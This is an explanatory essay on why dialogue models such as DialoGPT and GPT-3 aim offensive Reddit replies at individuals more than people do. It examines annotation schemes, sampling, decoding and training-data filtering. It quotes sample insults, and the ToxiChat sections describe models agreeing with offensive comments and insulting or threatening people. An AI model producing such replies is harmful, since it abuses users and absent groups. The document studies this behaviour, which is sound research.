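# Why generated dialogue can diverge from its training data in who it targets

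## Who an insult is aimed at, and where a model can depart from its data

Dialogue models are programs that write the next message in a conversation. They learn from large collections of human text, much of it from public discussion sites such as Reddit, where users reply to one another. Along with grammar and facts, they pick up people's hostility, but not always in the same proportions. For example, a model's replies can differ from its training text in who they insult.

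Suppose a Reddit user writes that cyclists are a menace and that none of them can read a traffic light. Another user replies, "Half of them can't read, full stop." A dialogue model replies to the same comment, "You sound like a terrible driver." Both replies are mildly rude, but the human's joins the attack on cyclists, while the model's attacks the person complaining about them. Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Just Say No*, found a similar pattern when they had DialoGPT and GPT-3 respond to Reddit threads. The models' hostile replies tended to target individuals, whereas those of Reddit users also targeted demographic groups. This is puzzling because such models learn from text written by people like the second user.

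### Four targets

The target of a hostile utterance is the person or group it attacks. The addressee is the person the speaker is talking to, usually the author of the preceding message. In the exchange about cyclists, both replies have the same addressee, the complaining user, but different targets. A reply also has a stance, which is whether it agrees with, disagrees with or is neutral towards an earlier message. For example, replying "So true" to an insult expresses agreement with it without adding a new insult.

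A hostile reply in a thread can attack its addressee, another participant, an absent individual such as a politician, or a group. An attack is person-directed if it targets an individual, present or absent, and group-directed if it targets people as members of a demographic, political or other group. A comment on Reddit has one addressee but an unknown number of silent readers. The theory of audience design holds that speakers shape what they say for those who hear it, including people they are not addressing.

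Researchers who label abusive text classify its targets in different ways. In *Understanding Abuse*, Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017) distinguished abuse directed at a specific individual or entity from abuse directed at a generalised group, and separately distinguished explicit from implicit abuse. Directed abuse names its victim, tags a username or uses a pronoun, so the category includes both an insult to a senator and an insult to the last commenter. Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019) described the Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID), a collection of 14,100 tweets, in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*. Its "individual" category is just as broad, covering celebrities, named private people and unnamed participants in the conversation.

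*Introducing CAD* (Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) comes closer. Its Contextual Abuse Dataset of Reddit posts and comments separates abuse "to" a person in the thread from abuse "about" a person outside it, though "to" covers anyone who has commented, not just the addressee. *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), another set of Reddit threads, has the most detailed scheme. It records whether a comment concerns its own author, another participant, somebody else, or a group that includes one of them, but "another participant" need not be the addressee.

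"Individual" is therefore a wider category than "addressee". The individual targets on the list that Baheti and colleagues gave their annotators included celebrities, Reddit users and comment authors. The 2021 result that models attack individuals more than people do therefore doesn't show that they attack the person they are answering.

Other researchers count only the narrow category, which excludes attacks on third parties. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2020) did this in *Nice Try, Kiddo*, a study of personal attacks in replies to Twitter posts, as do the labelling instructions in *Annotation of Positive vs Negative User Interactions for Social Sign Prediction* (2026). *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025) draws an intermediate line, separating targets inside the conversation from those outside it. A rate of "personal attacks" from one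 of these schemes is a poor guide to the rate another would give for the same text.

The four targets also overlap. "You people are all the same" attacks the addressee by attacking a group they belong to. DialoGPT generated the reply "I hate how much of a victim complex you guys have" to a Twitter post defending the Black Lives Matter movement. Sheng and colleagues present this as an attack on the post's author. Chandra, Pathak and colleagues (2020), whose *AbuseAnalyzer* dataset comes from the lightly moderated social network Gab, give "you all" as a typical sign of an attack on a group. Two careful teams could therefore label the same sentence differently, one as an attack on the addressee and the other as an attack on a group.

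An insult can also target the addressee without using the word "you". Sheng and colleagues give the example "those who promote veganism are arrogant fools", which is a personal attack when it answers someone who has just said that everyone should be vegan, but not when it answers someone who does not understand veganism. In the Contextual Abuse Dataset, annotators needed earlier messages for roughly 25% to 32% of their abuse labels, sometimes just to work out whom a pronoun meant. The motive for an insult is even harder to identify. *Directions in Abusive Language Training Data* (2020), a review of abuse datasets, points out that a woman may receive personal insults because she is a woman, even if none of them mentions her sex.

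### How often people attack each target

Human base rates for who is targeted by insults vary a great deal with where researchers looked. In OLID, 2,507 of 4,089 targeted insults and threats (61%) were aimed at an individual, 1,152 (28%) at a group, and the rest at something else, such as an organisation or an event. In *ConvAbuse*, Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser (2021) went back to the same tweets and separated those aimed at the second person from those aimed at third parties, so their counts can be compared with the Reddit and Gab figures.

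| Human text | Person spoken to | Other individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter (OLID, recount by Cercas Curry and colleagues) | 47% | 16% | 36% |
| Reddit (Vidgen and colleagues) | 11% (anyone in the thread) | 11% | 79% |
| Gab (Chandra and colleagues) | 9% | 32% | 58% |

The Reddit row gives shares of 5,190 abuse labels, and a comment could receive more than one label. The row combines identity groups (2,712 labels) with political parties, occupations and other affiliations (1,366 labels).

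Much of the variation comes from sampling, and none of the following datasets is a random sample of what people say online. OLID came from Twitter searches for phrases such as "you are" and "he is", which favour abuse of individuals, and words such as "liberals", which favour abuse of groups. The Gab dataset came from posts filtered with a list of racist, sexist and xenophobic terms, so most of the abuse in it is aimed at groups. Vidgen and colleagues chose 16 Reddit communities where they expected a lot of abuse, and excluded candidates that targeted only one group.

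The table also shows that the individual being attacked is often not the person being addressed. About three quarters of attacks on individuals are in the second person on Twitter, but fewer than a quarter are on Gab. On Reddit, half target somebody in the thread. Another Reddit study, *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022), examined comments from abusive accounts by hand and classed 55.2% of them as generalised, a category that includes public figures as well as groups. Generalised identity attacks made up 22.4%, compared with 6.2% for identity attacks aimed directly at an author.

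The proportions look different in private conversation. Cercas Curry and colleagues labelled what people typed or said to three conversational systems, and 92% of the abuse they found was aimed at the system itself. People may well treat a machine differently from a person, so the figure is a poor guide to quarrels between people. It still shows how much the target can depend on the setting, since a two-party chat has only one other participant to insult.

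A study of generated text therefore needs a suitable human baseline, which is the human text it compares with the model's output. This baseline may differ from the training data. For example, Reddit users' replies to the test threads make a sensible baseline for a model trained on text from other years or websites, but a difference between those replies and the model's output does not by itself show that the model has departed from its training data.

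### From a thread to a reply

A language model predicts text one word, or fragment of a word, at a time. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next word. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the words that come next in the training text get higher probabilities.

To answer a thread, the model starts from the thread's messages and computes the probabilities of what would follow them. This is conditioning. For a thread $c$ and a reply $r$ made of words $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its words:

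$$p(r \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(r_i \mid c, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

Each word becomes part of the context for the next one, so an early "you" or "they" can do much to settle the target.

Decoding turns a model's probabilities into a reply by picking words at random from them, taking the likeliest, or mixing the two methods. A model trained only to predict text is called a base model. Post-training is later training, often on human ratings of replies, that turns a base model into an assistant. It deliberately shifts the probabilities towards replies that people rate as helpful or harmless, and so away from plain imitation of the original text.

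### Six places where a difference can enter

The share of a model's replies that attack target $t$ is an average over the threads in the test and over the replies the model could give to each:

$$s(t) = \sum_c w(c) \sum_r q(r \mid c)\, \ell(t \mid r, c)$$

Here $w(c)$ is the weight of thread $c$ in the test, and $q(r \mid c)$ is the probability that decoding from the model's probabilities $p(r \mid c)$ produces reply $r$. The label $\ell(t \mid r, c)$ equals 1 if the labeller records $t$ as the reply's target and 0 otherwise. For simplicity, each reply has at most one target. The human share has the same form, but with $q(r \mid c)$ replaced by the probability that a person writes $r$.

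The quantity $s(t)$ is a share of all replies. Studies often report the share of hostile replies instead, which is $s(t)$ divided by its sum over all targets. A model can score lower than people on one measure and higher on the other. Suppose 1,000 human replies contain 60 attacks on groups and 40 on individuals, while 1,000 model replies contain 10 attacks on groups and 20 on individuals. The model's replies attack individuals half as often as the human replies do, but individuals make up 67% of the model's targets, compared with 40% for people.

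The two shares would match, apart from chance, if the model had learnt people's reply probabilities exactly, the decoder drew words in proportion to those probabilities, and the threads and labels were the same for the training data and the generated text. A gap larger than chance would produce means that at least one of these conditions has failed. Such a gap is a distribution shift, a difference in how often things occur in two bodies of text. It can arise at six places.

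A model's hostile replies can target the addressee at a different rate from those in its training data simply because the test uses a different mix of contexts. Suppose a model copies human behaviour perfectly, and people's hostile replies target the addressee 10% of the time in threads about some group and 70% of the time in quarrels between two users. If four fifths of the hostile replies in the training data come from threads about a group, the overall rate there is 22%. In a test where each context supplies half of the hostile replies, the rate would be 40%, with no change in how the model responds in either context. This can happen in practice because abuse is scarce in random samples, so researchers often seek out threads that already contain it.

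The text on Reddit may differ from the Reddit data used to train a model, because developers select and clean the text first. DialoGPT's developers removed threads that contained certain offensive phrases. A filter like this could catch slurs against groups more reliably than remarks like "you have no idea what you're talking about", so that a larger share of the remaining hostility is aimed at individuals. Checking whether this happened requires examining the filtered text, because the unfiltered site would not show the filter's effect.

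A model can also depart from its data because it learns imperfectly. Training rewards it for predicting all words well on average, and hostile replies are a small part of the data; Vidgen and colleagues cite an estimate that abuse may be as little as 0.1% of English-language social media. A model can therefore get the targets of those replies wrong with almost no effect on its average performance. Some insults also require less context than others. Sheng and colleagues observe that "You're a troll" works as a reply to practically any post. To insult the right group, a model must have followed who the thread is about. A weak grasp of context plausibly favours the all-purpose insult, though the observation alone does not establish this.

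Decoding can distort correct probabilities. If an attack on the addressee were the most likely reply to a comment, with a probability of 40%, a decoder that always chose the most likely reply would produce that attack every time.

Post-training is partly intended to make a model depart from its data. Raters might penalize slurs against groups more than personal retorts, which would make the remaining hostility more personal. They might just as easily penalize rudeness to the user most, which would have the opposite effect. Neither possibility can explain the 2021 Reddit result, because DialoGPT and the version of GPT-3 in that study had not been trained on human ratings, but either could explain a divergence in later assistants.

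Finally, the difference may come from the labels. Chandra and colleagues trained a classifier to sort abusive Gab posts by target. It labelled 491 posts as aimed at the second person, where human annotators had found 389, and 111 of the 491 were really attacks on groups. One of these was a sarcastic post against Jews, which the classifier mislabelled because it contained the word "you". Large language models, which now do much of this labelling, have a related weakness. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, had Anthropic's model Claude Haiku judge news comments that human raters had found non-toxic. It flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words, whereas a single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. The pronoun itself was partly responsible, since changing "you" to "they" in a sample of clearly harmless replies from deeper in the threads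 cut the flags from 28.4% to 19.5%. Claude Haiku was labelling toxicity, not target, but a harmless reply full of "you" can easily be mistaken for an attack on the addressee once it has been flagged as hostile. Using the same labeller for people and models does not remove this bias if the models say "you" more often.

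## DialoGPT and GPT-3 answering Reddit threads

The finding about targets takes up one paragraph and one chart in a study by Baheti and colleagues, who mainly wanted to know whether dialogue models endorse offensive remarks. They built ToxiChat, a collection of 2,000 Reddit threads, and added a reply from DialoGPT and another from GPT-3 to each thread. They paid crowd workers to label every message for offensiveness, target and stance.

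### Building the collection

Reddit users wrote the threads between May and October 2019. Each thread has a title, an opening post of up to 70 words and one or more comments of up to 50 words each. Half of the threads came from anywhere on Reddit, and the other half from ten communities with many offensive threads, including r/MensRights, r/TwoXChromosomes, r/atheism, r/islam and r/Libertarian.

Because offensive comments are rare in a random sample, the team picked only 500 of the 1,000 threads from each source at random. In the other 500, the last comment had at least a 0.7 probability of being offensive, according to a classifier. They had trained this classifier on the Social Bias Inference Corpus, a collection of posts that annotators had marked for offence and for prejudice against social groups. At least half of the threads in ToxiChat therefore end in a comment that was automatically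 classified as offensive.

The version of Microsoft's DialoGPT used here has 345 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on a filtered set of 147 million Reddit comment threads. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on a much wider range of web text, so Reddit users are at best a rough guide to what its training data contained. To get replies like a Reddit user's, the team wrote a prompt that described the text as a conversation between multiple people on Reddit, without naming the community, and numbered the speakers. Both models generated text by nucleus sampling, which draws each word at random from the most likely candidates.

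Five workers labelled each thread. They marked whether each message was offensive to anyone, choosing "yes", "maybe", "no" or "not sure". The team labelled a message offensive if at least two of the five chose "yes" or "maybe". Workers also picked targets from a list of 41 groups and three kinds of individual (celebrity, Reddit user and comment author).

In a sample record from Ecosyste.ms' *Toxic Classification Model* (2024), a copy of the documentation for the data, a user asks why the rest of Reddit is so hostile to libertarians. Someone answers that the rest of Reddit are communists, and a third user counters that most are Democrats. Both comments are labelled offensive, the first to communists and the second to Democrats, so the bar for offence was low. DialoGPT's reply insults socialism and includes the words "don't tell me how to vote". Its only recorded target is socialists, although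 the second remark rebukes another user. GPT-3's reply, which disputes the number of Democrats, is labelled safe.

### What the models copied

In ToxiChat, people agreed with 41.62% of offensive comments and 12.89% of safe ones, a ratio of 3.2. Baheti and colleagues found that DialoGPT and GPT-3 reproduced this pattern in a weaker form and were almost twice as likely to agree with offensive comments as with safe ones. The team suspects that users who disagree with an offensive comment often don't reply to it.

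The 42% figure probably overstates how often Reddit users agree with offensive comments. Choosing threads that end in an offensive comment tends to bring in replies that agree with an earlier one, because workers labelled 90.7% of such replies offensive themselves. The team did not select the models' replies this way. The higher rate of agreement with offensive comments does not depend on this sample, however. The team also trained classifiers on ToxiChat and ran them over five million Reddit threads, where users again agreed about three times as often with offensive comments as with safe ones. The classifiers gave no confident stance label to about 27% of replies to offensive comments, compared with 9% of replies to safe ones.

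A second experiment tested the models only on threads ending in an offensive comment. The team's classifiers scored 500 replies from each model and 500 from Reddit users. This test also included Blender, a Facebook chatbot trained on Reddit and then on polite conversations between crowd workers.

| Source of replies | Average length | Judged offensive | Judged to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 9.0 words | 29.6% | 13.8% |
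| GPT-3 | 23.6 words | 41.0% | 18.6% |
| Blender | 16.7 words | 19.6% | 24.2% |
| Reddit users | 12.8 words | 29.8% | 21.0% |

DialoGPT and Reddit users gave offensive replies at almost the same rate, but this may be a coincidence. The human replies came from a different set of 500 threads, because the models' test threads had no further human reply to compare with. According to the documentation on Ecosyste.ms, the team also used their own classifiers to find the offensive test threads, so they used the same tools to select the threads and to assess the replies.

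The classifiers were least reliable on DialoGPT's replies. An F1 score is 1 if a classifier flags every offensive message and nothing else, and it falls with misses and false alarms. The offence classifier scored 0.704 on replies in general, 0.673 on GPT-3's and 0.489 on DialoGPT's. Two in-house annotators read DialoGPT's replies to 250 of the test threads and judged 26.0% offensive, fairly close to the classifier's figure. They found that 21.2% agreed with the offensive comment, well above the classifier's 13.8%.

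Blender's results show that a model can become less offensive without becoming less agreeable to offensive people. The in-house annotators judged only 13.6% of its replies offensive, but they found that 26.0% agreed with the offensive comment, a higher share than for any other model whose replies they read. Many of Blender's replies opened with sympathetic phrases like "I know right?"

Baheti and colleagues saw something similar when they trained DialoGPT further on Reddit replies that their classifier labelled safe. Measured by their classifiers, offensive replies fell from 29.6% to 16.0%, but agreement rose from 13.8% to 18.4%. Training on replies that were both safe and neutral towards the preceding comment worked better, with 18.2% offensive and 9.0% agreeing. In-house annotators also found this version better than the original, but put its rate of agreement at 17.2%. The team did not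 count whom the remaining offensive replies targeted, so the experiment does not show whether the extra training changed the targets as well as the amount of offence.

### Whom the offensive replies attacked

In the 2,000 labelled threads, the workers judged 179 of DialoGPT's replies (9%) and 389 of GPT-3's (19%) offensive, both lower rates than for the human comments. The team charted the ten most frequent targets for each source. Reddit users' offensive comments targeted both demographic groups, such as women, feminists, religious people and LGBTQ people, and individuals, such as celebrities and other Reddit users. The models' offensive replies leaned more towards individuals and women.

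Press coverage made the contrast sharper than it was in the study. The Next Web's *GPT-3 mimics human love for 'offensive' Reddit comments, study finds* (2021) reported that chatbots made more personal attacks, while Reddit users were more likely to target specific demographic groups. In the study, Reddit users attacked both individuals and demographic groups, and the models still attacked one very large group.

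Women did not drop down the models' list of targets along with feminists and religious people, so a general avoidance of insulting groups cannot alone explain the shift. The choice of threads may be part of the explanation. At least four of the ten communities that supplied half of the threads (r/Braincels, r/MensRights, r/MGTOW and r/TwoXChromosomes) are largely about women, men or relations between them, so the models would often have been replying to threads about women. This is an inference from the names of the communities, and the study does not test it.

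The team printed two examples of personal attacks by models, each with a different kind of victim. In one, a user mocks anti-feminists for wanting to see feminists burn, and the model answers that the only thing it wants to burn is "your bullshit". The label is "comment author". In the other, a user complains that Democrats and Republicans both "suck", and the model replies that Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump are "both trash". The label is "celebrity". This reply keeps the user's complaint but replaces the two political groups with a prominent member of each. It is a personal attack, but not on the user, who might well enjoy it.

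The replies that the team printed from the second experiment also include attacks on absent people. GPT-3 replied offensively to four of the five threads shown. Three of these replies insulted or threatened a person the thread was already attacking, and the fourth joined a complaint about women on dating sites. None attacked the person GPT-3 was answering. The team selected these examples, so they are weak evidence of how common each kind of attack is, but they show that a model can attack individuals by agreeing with a thread as well as by attacking the person it is answering.

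The chart of top targets is a poor measure of the shift's size. Workers had 41 labels for groups and only three for individuals, so attacks on groups could be spread across many more labels. Suppose a set of replies contains 100 attacks on groups and 60 on individuals, each spread evenly across the available labels. Each group label would receive two or three attacks and each individual label 20, so individuals would take the first three places in the chart even though groups were attacked more often. Workers used the same labels for text by people and by models, so the list does not create a difference by itself, but totals for individuals and groups would measure the difference better than a ranking does.

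The ranking of targets is also based on few offensive replies, 179 from DialoGPT and 389 from GPT-3. If half of each model's offensive replies had targeted individuals, the margin of error from chance alone would be about 7 percentage points for DialoGPT and about 5 for GPT-3. Samples this size would clearly show a large shift between individuals and groups, but the order of the less common groups could easily be due to chance.

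### Differences between the human and model samples

The team compared the models' replies with the human comments already in the threads, but most of those comments respond to a post, while each model replied to the last comment in a thread. The totals in the study imply that ToxiChat contains 2,623 human comments, not counting the opening posts. About 2,000 of them, or three quarters, are the first comment in their thread and so respond to the post.

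This could easily affect whom the replies target. A person answering a post may be reacting to a news story or a question, but in at least half of the threads the model was replying to a comment that a classifier had judged offensive. An insult to the commenter is a natural retort, and a human replying to the same comment might have made it too. The comparison would be fairer if the human replies had also come one turn later, after the same comments.

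The second imbalance is that a classifier selected 1,000 of the human comments, 38% of the total, for being offensive, while none of the models' replies were selected this way. The classifier's training data centred on prejudice against social groups, so it may have been better at recognizing attacks on groups than ordinary personal insults. Suppose half of people's hostile comments attack groups and half attack individuals, and the classifier catches 60% of the attacks on groups but only 30% of those on individuals. Two thirds of the hostile comments it selects would then attack groups. The sample would overstate how much of people's hostility is aimed at groups, so a model that copied people perfectly would seem to target groups less than they do.

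We can only infer whether this happened, because the study does not give the classifier's accuracy for different targets. However, whenever the selected comment attacked a group, the model could join in, so the selection should have increased the models' attacks on groups too. The models joined in less often than one might expect if they had learnt to agree as readily as people do.

Agreement may account for part of the change in targets. A reply that endorses an insult to a group becomes an attack on that group, even if it names nobody. In a screenshot of the labelling form, for example, the reply "No surprises there" follows an insult to the state of Alabama, and its target is listed as "people from a region". A source that agrees less often will therefore have fewer attacks on groups.

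Suppose that people and a model each reply to 100 comments attacking a group. People agree with 42 and insult the commenter in another 10, while the model agrees with 21 and insults the commenter in another 10. If agreement counts as offensive, individuals are the target of 19% of the people's offensive replies and 32% of the model's. The model's share is higher only because it endorsed fewer attacks on groups, since both made the same number of personal attacks. The 21 is invented, but the classifiers found less agreement with offensive comments from DialoGPT and GPT-3 than from Reddit users. Comparing only replies that are offensive in their own right would remove this effect. Most of the models' offensive replies were of that kind, which limits how much of the shift toward individuals can be explained by lower agreement.

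How much of each thread the models received is less certain. The study describes both as answering "the comments part of the threads", because DialoGPT had trained only on comments. Taken literally, this excludes the title and opening post, which often identify the group that a thread is about. Without them, a model would be more likely to target the person it is replying to. In the second experiment, however, one of GPT-3's replies insults a basketball player named Beal, who appears in the title and post but not in the comment it was answering, so GPT-3 had almost certainly received the post. If the two models received different amounts of context, their shared shift towards individuals is harder to attribute to a missing post.

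Reply length is an unlikely cause for a similar reason. In the second experiment, DialoGPT's replies were about 30% shorter than Reddit users' and GPT-3's were more than 80% longer, yet both models' targets shifted in the same direction. Short replies leave little room to describe a group, which could help explain DialoGPT's shift but not GPT-3's. Length may still affect the overall rate of offence, since a longer reply has more room for offensive content.

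The subject of a thread can also affect how many personal attacks it attracts. Sheng and colleagues found that both people and DialoGPT made more personal attacks in discussions around marginalized communities. ToxiChat draws heavily on communities concerned with gender, religion and politics, so its results may not hold for threads on other topics, such as cooking.

### Labels that annotators disagreed on

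The workers often disagreed about what was offensive. Baheti and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Pairs of workers gave the same offence label 82.8% of the time. Because most messages were harmless, pairs labelling at random in the same overall proportions would have agreed about 70% of the time. Alpha was therefore only 0.42 overall, with 0.45 for human comments and 0.32 for model replies.

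The team attribute the lower alpha for models to incoherent replies. The workers judged about 25% of DialoGPT's replies and 12.5% of GPT-3's implausible in context. The in-house annotators, who read only answers to offensive comments, judged 34.8% of DialoGPT's implausible. It is hard to tell whom a nonsensical reply attacks, and a worker who sees the word "you" in one may assume it targets the comment author. Alpha also tends to be lower when one label is rare, as "offensive" was for DialoGPT, so incoherence may not explain the whole gap between 0.45 and 0.32.

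The alphas for offence do not measure whether workers agreed on targets. That agreement matters more here, since phrases like "you people" do not specify the target.

Requiring only two votes out of five also counts some harmless replies as offensive. If each worker independently flagged 5% of harmless messages by mistake, about 2.3% would receive at least two votes. Those mistakes would make up roughly 40 of the 179 replies counted as offensive for DialoGPT. The real error rate may be lower. The team compared the combined labels with a careful in-house annotator's labels on 40 threads and got an F1 score of 0.91 for offence. But that check covered people and models together, and 40 threads would contain only a handful of offensive replies from DialoGPT.

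The workers also knew which replies came from chatbots, because the form marked them. They rated only those replies for plausibility, so the 25% and 12.5% can't be compared with a figure for human replies. Short comments by real people can also look incoherent, especially to someone who doesn't follow the community. Knowing that a machine wrote a reply might have made workers more forgiving of it, or more inclined to take an odd remark as an insult. Hiding the source of each reply would have avoided this problem.

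ToxiChat's annotators labeled 179 of DialoGPT's replies offensive. Even if all of them had been replies to the 1,000 threads selected for offensive comments, the rate there would be 17.9%. The in-house annotators found 26.0% on their 250 offensive threads. Different threads may explain some of the gap, and stricter or more attentive annotators may explain the rest.

### Counting the targets again

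The released data would allow a better comparison than the chart. As the sample record on Ecosyste.ms shows, every message has its own list of targets, and each model reply also has a plausibility label and a stance towards every earlier message. So anyone can separate "comment author" from celebrities and other Reddit users, and count all attacks on groups together instead of ranking them one by one.

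The selection problem is harder to fix, because the sample record does not show which community a thread came from or whether the team chose it at random. One solution would be to run the original classifier on the models' replies and compare only those that score at least 0.7 with human comments that also score at least 0.7, so that both have passed the same filter. A recount could also drop implausible replies and compare people and models within each stance. If the models still attacked individuals more often after these changes, neither selection nor weaker agreement could explain the whole shift. People and models would still have been answering different things, and removing that difference would require new human replies to the same 2,000 final comments.

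## What the training data contained, and how changing it changes personal attacks

DialoGPT was not trained on the Reddit comments in ToxiChat, which date from May to October 2019. In *DIALOGPT*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) described training the model on Reddit discussions from 2005 to 2017 after removing offensive text. DialoGPT could therefore differ from Reddit users in whom it targets because its training data contained less offensive text than Reddit itself.

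### What DialoGPT and GPT-3 learnt from

Discussions on Reddit branch as people reply, and Zhang and colleagues treated each branch, from its first message to its last, as one training conversation. They dropped some conversations for reasons such as web addresses, markup or a length of more than 200 words. To reduce offensive content, they also removed conversations whose reply matched a phrase on a large blocklist of forbidden words and phrases, and left out many subreddits (Reddit's communities) that seemed likely to contain such content. They also removed bland replies, in which 90% of the three-word sequences had occurred more than 1,000 times. The remaining conversations came to 1.8 billion words.

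The team did not name the phrases or the subreddits in its description of the data. This matters because half of ToxiChat's threads come from ten communities chosen for their offensive comments, and DialoGPT may never have trained on some of those communities. If it didn't, it was replying in their threads to people whose habits it had little chance to learn.

The blocklist applied to the reply the model was supposed to learn, but not to the message before it. Suppose a comment insults immigrants, one user joins in with a slur, and another tells the commenter to grow up. The filter drops the exchange containing the slur and keeps the other, so a model could learn that people rebuke such comments more often than they do. In a long branch, nearly every message is also a reply, so the exemption for preceding messages may have covered little more than opening messages.

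The blandness filter could have raised or lowered the share of attacks that are personal. "You are an idiot" and "this is so true" both consist of very common sequences. Removing replies like the first takes out stock personal insults, while removing replies like the second takes out agreement, including agreement with insults to groups. Bland replies made up only about 1% of the data, though short insults and short agreements may be common among them.

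Some of what DialoGPT learnt predates these filters, because Zhang and colleagues started from GPT-2, an earlier model from OpenAI trained on web pages. The model was still sometimes hostile, and the team withheld the code for generating replies because of "occasional toxic outputs".

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models to see how developers remove harmful text. GPT-3's developers used a quality filter, a classifier that discarded web documents too unlike a reference collection of books, Wikipedia articles, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

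A quality filter is a poor way to remove hostility. Stranisci and Hardmeier built one similar to OpenAI's, with the upvoted pages as its reference, and ran it on sentences that mentioned named people. It discarded 45% of all the sentences but kept 69.3% of those that word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged as harmful, so the share of sentences that were flagged rose by about a quarter. Their filter only approximated OpenAI's, but the result gives no reason to think that GPT-3's training data contained few slurs.

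### Slurs, swearing and polite insults

A blocklist could make the remaining hostility more personal, because slurs are easy to match and put-downs such as "you clearly didn't read the article" are not. That would happen only if people use listed words more often against groups than against individuals. If 60 of 100 hostile replies attack groups and 40 attack individuals, a blocklist that removes half of the attacks on groups and a quarter of those on individuals leaves 30 of each, and the individuals' share rises from 40% to 50%. If the two removal rates are swapped, 45 attacks on groups and 20 on individuals remain, and the individuals' share falls to 31%. The second case is quite possible, because people also swear at each other, and some attacks on groups, such as "none of them can read a traffic light", contain no words that a blocklist would match.

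Baheti and colleagues measured profanity in the offensive replies as a whole, not separately for each target. They applied a list of 378 "bad" words, phrases and search patterns, first to the offensive replies in the 2,000 labelled threads, then to all replies in their second experiment, where every thread ended in an offensive comment.

| Source | Offensive replies containing a listed term, labelled threads | All replies containing a listed term, second experiment |
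|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 3.35% | 5.6% |
| GPT-3 | 39.59% | 26.6% |
| Reddit users | 66.47% | 16.6% |

In the labelled threads, six of DialoGPT's 179 offensive replies (3.35%) contained a listed term, and the other 173 were offensive without one. Baheti and colleagues conclude that removing offensive phrases from the training data reduced DialoGPT's profanity but did not eliminate its offensive behaviour. Their conclusion is reasonable, although DialoGPT and GPT-3 also differ in size, the rest of their training data and the length of their replies.

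The gap between GPT-3 and Reddit users is less certain. A classifier had selected 1,000 of the human comments for being offensive, and it may have been more likely to select comments with obvious bad words. In the second experiment the order reversed, and GPT-3 used listed terms more often than Reddit users did, perhaps because its replies were nearly twice as long. Only the finding that DialoGPT rarely used listed terms was consistent across both measurements.

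GPT-3's offensive replies also leaned towards individuals, even though its training data had not gone through DialoGPT's blocklist and about 154 of its 389 offensive replies contained terms on that list. DialoGPT's filter therefore can't be the whole cause of the shift, though it may have added to the shift in DialoGPT, on top of whatever affected both models.

The ToxiChat data would allow a rough test of this, because about a third of Reddit users' offensive comments contain no listed term. If those comments attack individuals about as often as DialoGPT's replies do, the blocklist would plausibly explain DialoGPT's share of the shift. If they attack groups as much as the profane comments do, the blocklist probably made little difference to the targets.

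### What blocklists take out

A blocklist's effect also depends on which words it contains. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested two well-known lists on pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The Shutterstock list, which Google used to clean the training data of its T5 model, mostly caught sexual words such as "porn" and "nude". A list derived from the Hatebase collection of slurs mostly caught terms connected with race and women, including "slave" and "blacks", but one of its five most frequent matches was "married to". Filtering with the Shutterstock list would therefore remove a lot of sexual language from a model's training data but leave many racial slurs.

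The Shutterstock list removed 2.3% of the mentions of Western men and 4.2% of the mentions of Western women, and the Hatebase list removed less than 1% of the mentions of any group that Stranisci and Hardmeier examined. Such small removals can still matter if hostile text is concentrated in them.

In a later audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at which groups' mentions are filtered out. They ran the same two lists and two toxicity classifiers on web sentences, and 72,659 sentences set off at least one of the four filters. Among these, the Shutterstock list flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people, compared with 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. It also flagged 61.4% of sentences mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men. The Hatebase list flagged transgender mentions less often than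 cisgender ones, 3.5% against 5.7%, because its slurs do not include vocabulary about transgender people.

Much of the flagged text was harmless. Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences the automated systems disagreed on, so this figure overstates how often filters are wrong in general. Still, it shows that filters remove neutral and friendly mentions of groups as well as attacks. The remaining text would discuss those groups less often in any tone, so a model trained on it might insult them less simply because it mentions them less.

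Women are a counterexample, because they stayed near the top of DialoGPT's targets even though both audits found that the Shutterstock list removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men. DialoGPT's blocklist may have contained different words, and it was applied to Reddit comments rather than web pages, so its effect may have been different. But if it did reduce talk about women, that did not stop the model from attacking them.

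Filters also miss some harmful text. Stranisci and colleagues ran MD-Judge, a model that screens text for harm, on 257,210 sentences that had passed all four filters. It flagged 2,948 of them in a category covering toxicity and harmful representation. Many of these may be false alarms, since the students would also have kept 91.3% of what MD-Judge and two similar models flagged.

### Newer ways to clean the data

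Instead of using a blocklist or raw text, developers can filter training data with a toxicity classifier. *IF-GUIDE* (2025), a study of ways to make models less toxic, calls word filtering brittle and compares it with removing any training example that a classifier scores above 0.25. A classifier can recognize "you clearly didn't read the article" as hostile, so it could remove some of the personal attacks that a blocklist leaves behind. But if it reacts to the word "you" as Claude Haiku did in Yue and Vance's experiment, it will also delete harmless replies to other people, and the model will learn less about how people address one another.

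Other methods change the text without discarding whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In tests on medical knowledge, this suppressed the unwanted knowledge as effectively as removing documents, with less damage to other abilities. A similar filter for hostile comments might hide a slur but leave enough of the sentence to identify the group. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes rewriting toxic passages in milder language and training models on the result. This could turn an insult to a group into a complaint about the same group, so the training text might keep more of the mix of targets found in human writing than it would after deletion.

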